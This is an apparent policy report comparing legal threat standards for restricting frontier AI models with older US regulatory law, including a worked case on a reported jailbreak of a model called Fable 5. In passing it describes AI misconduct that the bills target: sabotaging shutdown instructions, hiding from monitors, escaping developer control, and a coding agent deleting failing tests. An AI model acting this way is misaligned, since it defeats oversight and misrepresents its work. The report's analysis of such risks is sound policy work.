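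Regulators in other fields have also tended to treat a one-in-a-thousand risk as serious. Sadowitz, a risk researcher at Harvard, cites a survey which found that regulators acted fairly consistently on risks of that size. For smaller risks, they also considered factors such as the number of people exposed and the cost of control.

Benzene exposure can be compared with a background level, because everyone in the United States breathes a little benzene outdoors. OSHA set its limit at 1 part per million partly so that employers wouldn't have to remove concentrations only slightly above that level. For AI, the background is the help that a search engine or an older model already provides, and it rises with every release.

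Stevens also suggested that OSHA could act on weaker evidence by requiring air monitoring and medical tests at exposures below its limit, to check whether it had set the limit correctly. A review law could similarly let officials demand incident reports about a model before they had enough evidence to restrict it.

Congress can instead place the burden of proof on the company, as it does when a drug maker seeks approval for a new medicine. Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action* proposes this for the most advanced AI systems. The developer would have to prove that a system was suitable for release, and accredited auditors could prohibit one that posed a "significant unresolved risk". The Benzene case also required a "significant" risk, but OSHA had the burden of proving it. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, the institute's proposal would keep it off the market, while a regulator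 with OSHA's burden could not block its sale.

### "Credible evidence" in foreign-investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. It can refer a deal to the President, who may suspend or prohibit it.

Section 4565 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the President to make two findings before he acts. He must have "credible evidence" that leads him to believe the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". He must also judge that other laws, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, do not give him adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the threat.

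The first finding is easy to make because the President needs only credible evidence that the buyer might do something threatening, not proof that it plans to do harm or probably will. The statute sets no minimum amount of damage. It lists ten factors for him to consider, including effects on critical infrastructure and critical technologies, plus any other factor that he or the Committee thinks appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* describes the standard in similarly broad terms, as covering transactions that pose a national security risk. Courts cannot review the President's findings, but a buyer can still challenge the procedure, as *Ralls v. CFIUS* showed.

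The second finding would be worth copying in an AI law. An official who wanted to withdraw a model would have to explain why existing powers, such as those of the Federal Trade Commission, could not handle the danger.

The Committee's own analysis is more structured. Before it suspends a deal, refers it to the President or imposes conditions, it must analyse the "threat, vulnerabilities, and consequences to national security". Its regulations define the threat by the buyer's intent and capability, the vulnerabilities by how exposed the American business is, and the consequences by what could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited those vulnerabilities. A model has no buyer in this sense, so officials would have to identify likely attackers and judge how much the model adds to their abilities. If the concern is that a model could escape its developer's control, officials would have to assess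 the model itself in place of an attacker.

### The CFIUS timetable and mitigation

CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal after it accepts the companies' notice. The Director of National Intelligence must deliver an analysis of the threat within the first 30 days. If serious concerns remain, the Committee investigates for up to another 45 days. It can extend the investigation once, by 15 days, in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to announce his decision.

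The whole process can therefore take 120 days, twice the 60-day maximum that the American AI Security Act would give the NSA. It can take longer in practice because the 120 days don't start until the Committee accepts the notice, they pause during a lapse in government appropriations, and companies can withdraw a notice with permission and resubmit it. Companies can usually wait four months to complete a merger, but a developer whose rivals release new models every few weeks would lose much of a model's value in that time.

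For a faster review, companies can file a short declaration, generally of no more than five pages, and the Committee must respond within 30 days. It may clear the deal or ask for a full notice. A review process for AI could treat minor updates this way.

During a review, the Committee can suspend a deal that "may pose a risk" to national security. This standard is lower than the President's, and the suspension ends with the review. A law on frontier models could make the same distinction, letting officials impose a brief hold even when the evidence is too weak to justify a ban.

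CFIUS can also allow a deal on conditions. The statute lets it "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" that reduces the risk. It must first determine that the terms resolve its concerns, considering whether they are likely to work and whether officials can verify and monitor compliance. It must review the terms periodically and end or amend any no longer needed to address the threat. If a company breaks them, CFIUS can go to court for an injunction or require the company to notify it of further deals for five years.

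Mitigation is probably the best thing an AI law could borrow from foreign-investment review. A developer might keep a model on the market by vetting users of its hacking functions or by adding a classifier. Anthropic made similar promises when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted his controls in June, but no statute set out how officials should verify the promises or when the promises should expire. The danger is that if officials can threaten a ban based on thin evidence, they can also extract conditions that way, and few companies with a deal to close will want to argue.

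### "Undue or unacceptable risk" in supply-chain rules

Executive Order 13873, the 2019 order on technology from foreign adversaries, lets the Commerce Secretary block a transaction on three grounds (Federal Register, 2019). The first is "an undue risk of sabotage to or subversion of" information technology in the United States. The second is an "undue risk of catastrophic effects" on critical infrastructure or the digital economy. The third is that the transaction "otherwise poses an unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety of Americans.

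The first two grounds describe a kind of harm, and the second also suggests how large it must be. The third could cover almost any danger, so the Secretary rarely needs to fit a case into the other two. None of the three indicates how likely the harm must be. "Undue" and "unacceptable" mean that a risk is too high, but they don't define how high that is.

Regulations have done little to clarify what makes a risk "undue" or "unacceptable". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 791.2 Definitions* defines such a risk as one of "those risks identified in Section 1(a)(ii) of the Executive Order", which are the three grounds just described. In an unrelated rule on personnel security, the Code's *§ 32.156.7 Definitions* defines an unacceptable risk as a threat to people, property or records "which will not be tolerated by the Government", so such a threat meets the definition whenever officials decide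 not to tolerate it.

Under the 2019 order, the Secretary must prove that the supplier is tied to a foreign adversary. This requirement limits the Secretary's authority, and investigators can check for such ties in share registers and corporate records. But it has no equivalent for an American developer. If Congress copied the "undue or unacceptable risk" standard into a domestic AI law without the foreign-supplier requirement, the government would have very little left to prove.

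The Department of Commerce (2024) added some detail in a final rule on how it reviews these transactions. AGORA's *ICTS Transaction Review Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an unofficial copy, lists eleven criteria, including the severity of the harm, its likelihood and whether anything short of a ban would reduce it. These closely match parts of a threat test. However, the Secretary "may" evaluate the criteria but is not required to, and the rule assigns them no weights, so he could find a harm unlikely and still block the transaction.

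The procedure in the rule is stricter than the standard. Other agencies get 21 days to comment on the Secretary's assessment. If he goes ahead, he must write an initial determination that explains why the transaction meets the criteria, describes the factual basis and proposes either a ban or conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 791.1 Purpose* allows the companies to respond with evidence or suggest remedies before he makes a final decision. He may depart from these steps if following them fully would probably cause "unusual and extraordinary harm to the national security", but only in a way tailored to prevent that harm. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, which gave no supporting facts, would not have met the ordinary requirements.

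A Justice Department rule on Americans' bulk personal data uses similar words for whole classes of transactions. The Attorney General determines that a class poses "an unacceptable risk to the national security" because it may give countries of concern access to the data (Department of Justice, 2025). In a particular case, the government then has to show only that the transaction belongs to the class. An AI law could treat models that pass a given test of hacking skill as such a class. Developers would know in advance whether the law covered their models, but it would treat a model with excellent safeguards the same as one with none.

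| Part of the test | Benzene case | Foreign-investment review | Supply-chain rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Damage to workers' health | Impairment of national security | Sabotage, catastrophe, or any other danger to national security or Americans' safety |
| Size | "Material" impairment | No minimum | "Catastrophic" on one ground; otherwise no minimum |
| Likelihood | "Significant", with one in a thousand as an example | The buyer "might" act | "Undue" or "unacceptable" |
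| Comparison point | Whether a change in practices would reduce the risk | What the deal itself adds | None required |
| Strength of evidence | Substantial evidence | Credible evidence | A stated factual basis |
| Burden | Agency | President, with no court review of his findings | Commerce Secretary |
| Remedy | Exposure limit | Suspension, ban or conditions | Ban or conditions |

### Where the words "significant threat" appear

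The phrase "significant threat" does appear in existing law. New York's hazardous waste statute lets the state order a cleanup when waste at an old dump poses a "significant threat" to the environment. President Obama's 2015 order on foreign cyberattacks let the Treasury freeze the assets of people whose hacking was reasonably likely to result in a "significant threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The order did not define the phrase, but it also required the hacking to have one of several listed purposes or effects, such as disrupting a computer network.

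No enacted AI law appears to use "significant threat" as its test for restricting a model, although the states have passed so many AI laws that one could have escaped notice. California's SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *The FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. A lawyer seeking precedents on a "significant threat" from AI would therefore have to look to other fields, and would probably start with the Benzene case.

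### Exact numbers and broad words

A numerical threshold constrains officials because a judge can tell when they ignore it. If the threshold is 50 deaths, for example, a Commerce Secretary cannot order a shutdown on the grounds that he expects ten. The usual objection, that numbers become outdated quickly, applies to some thresholds more than others. Fifty deaths will be as serious in 2036 as they are now, and inflation will erode the value of a billion dollars fairly slowly. Computing thresholds become outdated much faster. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that only Congress could change the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

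An exact threshold for harm can also be less exact than it looks, because before a release an official has to forecast whether a model will contribute to 50 deaths, and two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. After an accident, officials can count the harm, which may be why the AI Kill Switch Act can use lower figures. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that unintended AI conduct that had caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage could trigger an emergency order. Certain behaviour that had not yet harmed anyone, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, could also trigger one.

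Broadly worded standards last longer, but companies can't predict how they will be applied. The U.S. Code (2006) already required "credible evidence" that a foreign investor might threaten national security, and the wording has barely changed since, though CFIUS now considers personal data as well as arms factories. In January 2025 President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel under this statute. President Trump allowed it in June, after the companies signed a mitigation agreement. The agreement may explain the difference, but the companies could not have known from the words "threatens to impair" which decision to expect.

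For frontier models, Congress could reasonably fix the kinds and size of harm, the burden of proof and the remedies in the statute, because none of these should change with the technology. It could have an agency set the tests of what a model can do, publish them and revise them as models improve. Since some of the agency's early judgments will be wrong, the remedies should be easy to undo. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which favours mandatory vetting, would make decisions to block a model "time-bound and reversible".

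A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 follows part of this plan. The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that to block a model, the government would need a judge's approval and would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of losses above $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the suspension, and no other agency could order one.

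The draft would restrict officials more than any of the older laws, and the company that wrote it would be one of the first it covered. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Commerce Secretary act without going to court. Press accounts of the draft don't mention any requirement to compare a model with other available products. Without one, a judge could suspend a model even if a rival product offered an attacker the same help.

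## Threat standards for frontier AI and a worked case

American lawmakers have written many tests for frontier AI, but most only determine which developers have duties or what they must report. A few would let an official stop a model. These vary widely in how much harm the official must expect, and some don't require the official to expect any.

### The classified benchmark

The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 only determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it. Because the benchmark measures only cyber skills, a model that could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking.

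Mondaq notes that this arrangement keeps the definition flexible but leaves developers unsure where the threshold will be. When President Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so the people training a model could not know whether the order would cover it. He also suspected that secrecy would hide a failure to agree on anything better than a count of computing operations.

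Officials have less reason to hide the passing score than the questions, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them. Ball's colleague Samuel Hammond suggested that the NSA keep its questions private but let anyone submit a model through a portal for scoring. A developer could then track a model's progress towards the passing score without seeing the questions. The NSA would probably have to limit the number of attempts, or developers could learn to keep a model just below the passing score.

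A secret entry threshold does limited damage while reviews are voluntary, because a developer surprised by the result can still release its model. A secret restriction standard would do much more damage, because a company can't design safeguards to meet requirements it can't see.

The August framework's definition reportedly refers to "state-of-the-art" capabilities, so a model could fall outside it when better ones appeared, even though it was just as dangerous as before. If the definition used a fixed benchmark instead, it might cover almost every new model in two years.

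### Deaths, injuries and dollars

California's SB 53 requires large developers to plan for "catastrophic risk" but gives no official the power to stop a release. An incident counts as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

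New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the figure at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. This was a restriction standard, but developers would have applied it to themselves, and the state could only have sued afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 also appears to use California's figure of more than 50 people.

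The FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives uses California's figures as a restriction standard, but widens the definition by adding help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power company, the attack probably falls outside California's definition because a human is overseeing it. The same attack could count under the federal bill. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon", and people could reasonably disagree about whether a few lines of code that exploit one flaw are a weapon.

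The figures also leave odd gaps. An accident that seriously injures 51 people meets the test, while one that kills 50 does not. If a model stole $1,000 from each of two million people, a court would have to decide whether this was a single incident. The bill excludes losses in the value of shares, so a fall in a hacked company's share price would not count towards the billion dollars.

The bill's definition of "imminent" is a bigger problem. The Commerce Secretary could act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". People normally call a danger imminent when it is about to cause harm, but read literally, this definition requires only that the risk exist now, even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could argue that any model with a foreseeable and material chance of someday causing a catastrophe qualifies. A court might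 well read the definition more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm be likely within, say, 90 days.

### Tests of capability and conduct

The American AI Security Act would have the NSA look for dangerous capabilities in AI models, such as the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Nearly every model that writes good code could help with some cyberattack. The word "serious" narrows the test a little, but neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* mentions a minimum level of harm or a comparison with other models.

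That is acceptable for deciding what the NSA should examine. But its recommendations would generally bind developers, so the agency could demand changes after finding that a model has a skill, without finding that its release would be dangerous. The Commerce Department might add a proper standard for restrictions when it writes the regulations, but the bill would be safer if Congress added one itself.

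Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further and would restrict AI based on capability alone. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their planned bill would permanently ban AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate humans. Officials would not have to consider safeguards or the likelihood of harm. Supporters could argue that no safeguards would hold against such a system. But the first half of the definition is vague. GPT-6 Astra and its rivals already exceed most people at some mental tasks, and WLRN's summary does not say on how many tasks a system must match humans.

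A weak test makes more sense when the only consequence is a report, because a mistaken report causes only some paperwork and perhaps some embarrassment. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers to report capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate" work on weapons of mass destruction. They would also have to report evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research, if they know or reasonably believe that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

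An amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 may have the wording closest to "significant threat." It defines an AI security risk to include disruption of critical infrastructure that is "reasonably likely to result in a significant impact" on security, which at least separates the likelihood of harm from its size. But the definition appears to determine which testing and defensive work counts as having a security purpose, not which models officials may stop.

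The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, bases emergency orders on what a model has done. It lists four kinds of incident that could lead to an order: interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last of these is very broad because it covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, even if the system causes no harm. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to fix a program and the agent instead deletes the tests the program was failing. Someone could call that an unintended goal, but few people would want Homeland Security to shut down the model over it. The figures of ten deaths and $100 million would still matter for plain mistakes, such as a hospital system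 that miscalculates a dose while pursuing the right goal.

Requiring orders to be proportionate should prevent the most unreasonable results. But a company would have to follow an order while disputing whether it was proportionate, so it would be better if the definition also set a minimum level of seriousness.

"Unacceptable risks", the phrase associated with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is vaguer than any of these tests. Officials could all agree to block models with unacceptable risks and still disagree about which models those are. Amodei warned in a September essay that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet, New Jersey 101.5 reports. If he is right, that is a strong argument for giving officials some power, but it would not help them decide whether a particular model's risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's October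 draft bill is much more useful for that decision because it specifies deaths, injuries, losses and imminence.

| Test | Source | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Classified cyber benchmark | Executive Order 14409 | Entry to voluntary review |
| More than 10^26 operations | FRONTIER Act; AI Risk Evaluation Act | Which models and developers the bill covers |
| Computing cost and revenue | AI Kill Switch Act | Which companies the bill covers |
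| Risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property | SB 53 | What developers must plan for |
| The same risk, "present or impending" | FRONTIER Act | Whether Commerce may restrict a model |
| Help with cyberattacks or certain weapons | American AI Security Act | What the NSA examines, and in practice what it may demand |
| Ten deaths, $100 million in damage or listed misconduct | AI Kill Switch Act | Whether Homeland Security may issue an order |
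| Human-level cognition or the ability to dominate humans | Sanders and Casar's planned bill | Whether the model is legal |

### What computing power and revenue can measure

Lawmakers favor computing power as an entry threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Models trained with more computing power also tend to be more capable, so the threshold covers roughly the right ones. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford auditors and lawyers.

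Neither number can establish that a deployment is dangerous. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so most of the computing behind them is the same. But the danger of each depended on its safeguards and users, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, and developers use both to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A developer just under the threshold could therefore cross it by making its model safer. It would be absurd to restrict the model for that reason, but crossing the threshold is harmless if the developer only has to publish a report.

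Cost has a similar weakness. The AI Kill Switch Act values computing at current cloud prices. If those prices halved, a system that would once have cost $150 million to develop would cost $75 million, and the bill might no longer cover it even though its capabilities were unchanged. When Homeland Security updates the definition each year, it would also have to consider a system's capabilities and how the developer makes the weights available, which are much more closely related to danger.

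Revenue is also a poor guide to the harm an unreleased model might do, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a model is the expected harm with the model available minus the expected harm without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the idea prominent in a 2024 paper on models with published weights. They asked what such models add to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine.

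Suppose criminals using existing tools break into 100 hospitals a year, and a new model raises the number to 150. Its marginal risk is 50 break-ins a year, and officials might have a good case for restricting it. A month later, a rival releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards. Criminals can now use either one, so withdrawing the first would prevent almost no break-ins.

But the rival could say the same. If officials judge the models one at a time, they will find that neither adds any risk, even though withdrawing both would prevent 50 break-ins a year. Small increases in risk cause a similar problem. If officials ignore any model that adds fewer than ten break-ins, and ten developers each release a model that adds five, hospitals suffer 50 more break-ins even though every developer passes the test.

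A law can deal with this by fixing the baseline, as the FRONTIER Act does in part. It excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore defend its chatbot's answer by pointing to a textbook, but not to another company's chatbot. The same definition counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and that clause doesn't mention foundation models. A developer would surely argue that the help is public if anyone can get it from a rival model, and a court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

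If officials restricted one of five similar models and left the other four on sale, the public would benefit very little, and customers would move to the other four companies. Congress could require the Secretary to explain how an order treats comparable models, and either to act against all of them or to justify any exception.

The comparison should also cover whole deployments, including their safeguards. An attacker can't replace a model whose safeguards fail with a rival that has the same hacking skill but working safeguards. The comparison should count the harm a model prevents too, since defenders use these models to repair flaws. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers weigh benefits against catastrophic risks when they assess a developer's safeguards, but the Act's definition of imminent catastrophic risk, the basis for an emergency order, includes no such balancing.

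Marginal risk can change within weeks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wrote in July that other American developers were close to matching Mythos 5 and that Chinese companies might not be far behind. An order that was well justified when a model was released could be nearly pointless by autumn, so officials should have to repeat the comparison whenever they renew the order.

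### The Fable 5 jailbreak under three tests

The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 is a useful illustration. No statute then in force contained the three tests below, and the thresholds are invented. The facts come from the two sides' public accounts, which leave out a lot.

A capability test might ask whether the model can find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit at least one of them once someone gets past its safeguards. Fable 5 meets this test on both sides' accounts. The government's account is that the jailbreak made what David Sacks called a "cyber weapon" operable, and Anthropic did not deny that the model had found flaws and written an exploit. But every model in Anthropic's comparison could probably meet the test too, so it is of little use for deciding which models to withdraw.

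A marginal-risk test would measure whether the jailbreak gave attackers materially more help than other models already on the market. Anthropic would say it didn't, since other models could do the tasks in Amazon's report. This is strong evidence about those tasks, but Amazon's researchers had found a way past the safeguards, and their report may have shown only some of what the model would do without them. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the government could argue for comparing everything the jailbreak might unlock with everything rival models would do for the same user.

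To settle this, testers would have had to try the technique on much harder tasks and then give the rival models the same tasks. Anthropic's published comparison came after the shutdown and covered the tasks in the report. Officials have published no comparison. The test therefore favours Anthropic on the public evidence, but less decisively than the company's results suggest.

Suppose a significant-threat test requires the government to show by written evidence that Fable 5 probably adds at least a one-in-a-thousand chance, over the next 30 days, of a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Justice Stevens used those odds as an example in the Benzene case, and the harm thresholds are California's.

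An official might estimate a 20 per cent chance that the jailbreak would work against critical systems, a 2 per cent chance that a hostile group would then find it and use it within the month, and a 10 per cent chance that such an attack would do damage on that scale. Multiplying these gives a chance of one in 2,500, which is below the threshold. If the first figure were 60 per cent, the chance would be about one in 830, and the government would meet the threshold. These figures are made up, but the calculation shows why the jailbreak's extent mattered so much. A few examples from Amazon were not enough to establish whether the right figure was 20 or 60 per cent.

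By Anthropic's account, the added danger was close to zero, which would not meet the test. The danger may have been large enough by the government's account, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put no evidence for it in his letter. Because the government had the burden of proof, it would lose even if Sacks was right about the danger, unless it had classified evidence to show a judge.

A weaker burden could reverse the result. If officials needed only "credible evidence" that the model "might" contribute to such an attack, as in foreign-investment review, Amazon's report would probably be enough.

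| Test | On the government's account | On Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Met | Met |
| Marginal risk | Met only if the jailbreak unlocked more than rival models offered | Not met |
| Significant threat, with written proof that it is probable | Not met on the public evidence | Not met |
| Significant threat, with credible evidence that it might exist | Probably met | Probably not met |

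Mythos 5 would easily pass a capability test and was probably more capable than most rivals, so its marginal risk could have been real. But only selected partners had access to it, and a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence of whether those partners would misuse a model that already had fewer safeguards. Showing a significant threat would have required evidence about the partners, such as the reported concern over links to China. Lutnick's first letter treated the two models alike despite these differences.

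The bills now in Congress would also have led to different results. The AI Kill Switch Act would almost certainly have given Homeland Security no power to act, because nobody had died, there was no known damage, and Amazon's work looks like the structured testing that the bill excludes. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could at least have argued that Fable 5 offered help with a cyber weapon. He would still have had to find a material risk of catastrophe and, for a final order, give his reasons in writing.

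### Remedies between a warning and a shutdown

Officials will often be unsure how dangerous a model is, so they need options between doing nothing and imposing the strictest measures. Rasser, a vice president at the technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, proposes that Congress create an independent review agency whose remedies would match its findings.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
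| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for misuse | Conditions on deployment, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review and escalation to other agencies |

The June jailbreak belongs in the top row by Anthropic's account, which means a patch would have been enough, and in the third or perhaps the fourth row by the government's. Taking the models away from everyone was not clearly necessary on either account. Officials began with that remedy, the harshest, but the dispute ended with milder measures. On 26 June Lutnick let selected institutions use Mythos 5 again, which resembles controlled access, and Anthropic's new classifier was in effect a patch.

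Even with the ladder, a developer will call a jailbreak narrow and an official will call it acute, so the terms in the left-hand column need the same definitions as any other threat standard. The ladder's advantage is that choosing the wrong row does less harm than wrongly ordering a total ban, since unnecessary logging wastes some of the developer's time but an unnecessary shutdown cuts off hospitals and banks.

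Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. For a credible and acute threat, his proposed agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review and could then impose a temporary order. Independent validation would follow, with a full written determination within 30 days. No restriction could continue without both the validation and the determination, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

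If such a review had begun on Friday, 12 June, it would have ended the following Monday, a large improvement for Anthropic, which had about 90 minutes. But the written determination, counted from the same Friday, would not have been due until 12 July, after Lutnick had lifted the controls on 30 June. Officials could therefore have kept Fable 5 offline for about two weeks without publishing full reasons. Congress could fix this by requiring a short written finding with the temporary order.

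The three days also leave the public exposed if the threat is as serious as officials fear. A reasonable compromise would let officials order a narrow hold at once, for example on the function that the jailbreak unlocked, but require them to wait for the review before doing anything broader.

Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for an emergency review, even though developers test frontier models for months, because the review would check one specific claim against results the agency already had from its pre-release review. This seems right for a jailbreak reported with instructions, since testers can try it the same day. It is less convincing for a vague report that a model has begun to behave strangely.

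The agency would also need staff. Rasser suggests building it around CAISI, which had conducted more than 40 evaluations but had roughly 30 staff and had received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped CAISI would cost about $84 million a year.

The AI Kill Switch Act also provides for graduated responses, but they are more technical. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, limit its users or computing power, disable a single capability, suspend the system, or move its customers to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies would have these options ready for a "credible risk" of an incident, but the Secretary could not order their use until an incident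 had occurred. Congress could usefully let him order the milder steps before an incident.

Even mild remedies have drawbacks. Anthropic's new classifier increased refusals of harmless coding requests, some of which presumably came from people trying to fix their own software. If officials can order a patch on weak evidence, developers may accumulate many patches that together make the model less useful to defenders. An agency should therefore have to review small restrictions as well as large ones, and remove those that no longer help.

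A graded remedy also works only if the developer has built the means to carry it out. In June, Anthropic had no quick way to separate American users from foreign ones. If the law required developers to prepare user checks and separate controls for dangerous functions, officials would have a choice of remedies the next time they had to respond quickly to a report.

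## Whether reviews can be repeated after a model is released

Officials reportedly tested and approved Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. They restricted it three days later, after Amazon reported a jailbreak. The model had not changed, but outsiders had found something the testers had missed or had not considered serious.

Models also change after release. A developer can retrain a model and keep its name, or connect it to new tools. A model that could only write text when it was reviewed may later get a web browser, an email account or the ability to run programs, and the original tests would not have measured what it can do with them. A developer may also loosen a safeguard, such as a filter that annoys customers by refusing harmless requests. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 sometimes refused such requests.

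### What a second look requires

Once a model is public, officials can open an account and test it like any other customer, within the developer's terms of use. This requires no special statute and is a good way to check a reported jailbreak. But it does not give them access to the model with its safeguards switched off, the developer's records of attempted misuse, or the developer's notes on what has changed since the last review. To get those from an unwilling developer, officials need a statute, just as they would before release. They could probably use the survey power in the Defense Production Act to get the documents, but not to require a new round of tests. They would need further authority to make the developer act on the results.

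A power to review models before deployment does not automatically cover later versions. Unless the statute treats a changed model as a new one, the developer can argue that the government has already reviewed it.

The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, which creates a voluntary program, provides for access to models before release but sets no schedule for reviewing them again. Officials must maintain the classified benchmark, but if they later lower the passing score, nothing in the order requires them to re-examine models already on the market. The order's only section on misuse after release directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, so it covers users rather than models.

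A developer could still submit an updated model as a new one, and the agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, provide for access after release. Both depend on the developer's consent.

### Intervals, modifications and incidents

A law can provide for repeat reviews at fixed intervals, when the developer substantially modifies the model, or after an incident. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, uses all three triggers. Other American proposals rely mainly on one or two.

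| Proposal | What prompts another look | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | A substantial modification | NSA |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act | The calendar, a substantial modification or an incident | Private auditors and licensed verifiers, with incident reports to Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Regular reviews and major incidents | Registered outside evaluators, with incident reports to Commerce |

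With a fixed interval, nobody has to decide whether anything important has happened, but a report may come late. Under the FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed verifier chooses how often to report based on how severe the risks are and how fast they are changing, but must report at least every six months. If the six months had started with Fable 5's release, a report would have been due by 9 December, almost half a year after the jailbreak.

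A trigger based on modification tracks changes to the model more closely. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access again before deploying a substantially modified model. The FRONTIER Act would require much less, only that the developer publish a new report by the time it deploys the modified version. The sponsors' June draft included a similar requirement, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as largely mirroring the state laws.

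The difficulty is deciding which changes should trigger another review. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is nearly circular, because the definition should establish which changes need an assessment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write better criteria.

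Those criteria matter more when a modified model has to wait for approval. Anthropic trained its new classifier in under three weeks. If a classifier counted as a substantial modification under the American AI Security Act, it might have had to wait 30 days for the NSA's review while the weaker version stayed in use. The rules should exempt changes that only tighten safeguards, or let developers deploy them during the review.

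Incident triggers direct officials to models that have gone wrong, but only if somebody notices and reports the incident. Definitions can also leave out important cases. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents covers stolen weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and some kinds of deception by a model, but it does not mention jailbreaks. The jailbreak Amazon discovered did not change the model and apparently hurt nobody, so it would have counted as neither a modification nor an incident. Commerce could have demanded an extra assessment if it had heard about the jailbreak, but Anthropic would have had no clear duty to report it. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to report credible evidence that a major safeguard has failed.

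The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would rely less on triggers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Evaluators already inside a company would presumably also learn of later changes without waiting for a report. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

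### Continuing powers in the European Union

The European Union has already enacted the kind of continuing power that Congress is debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office keeps all of these powers after a model is released.

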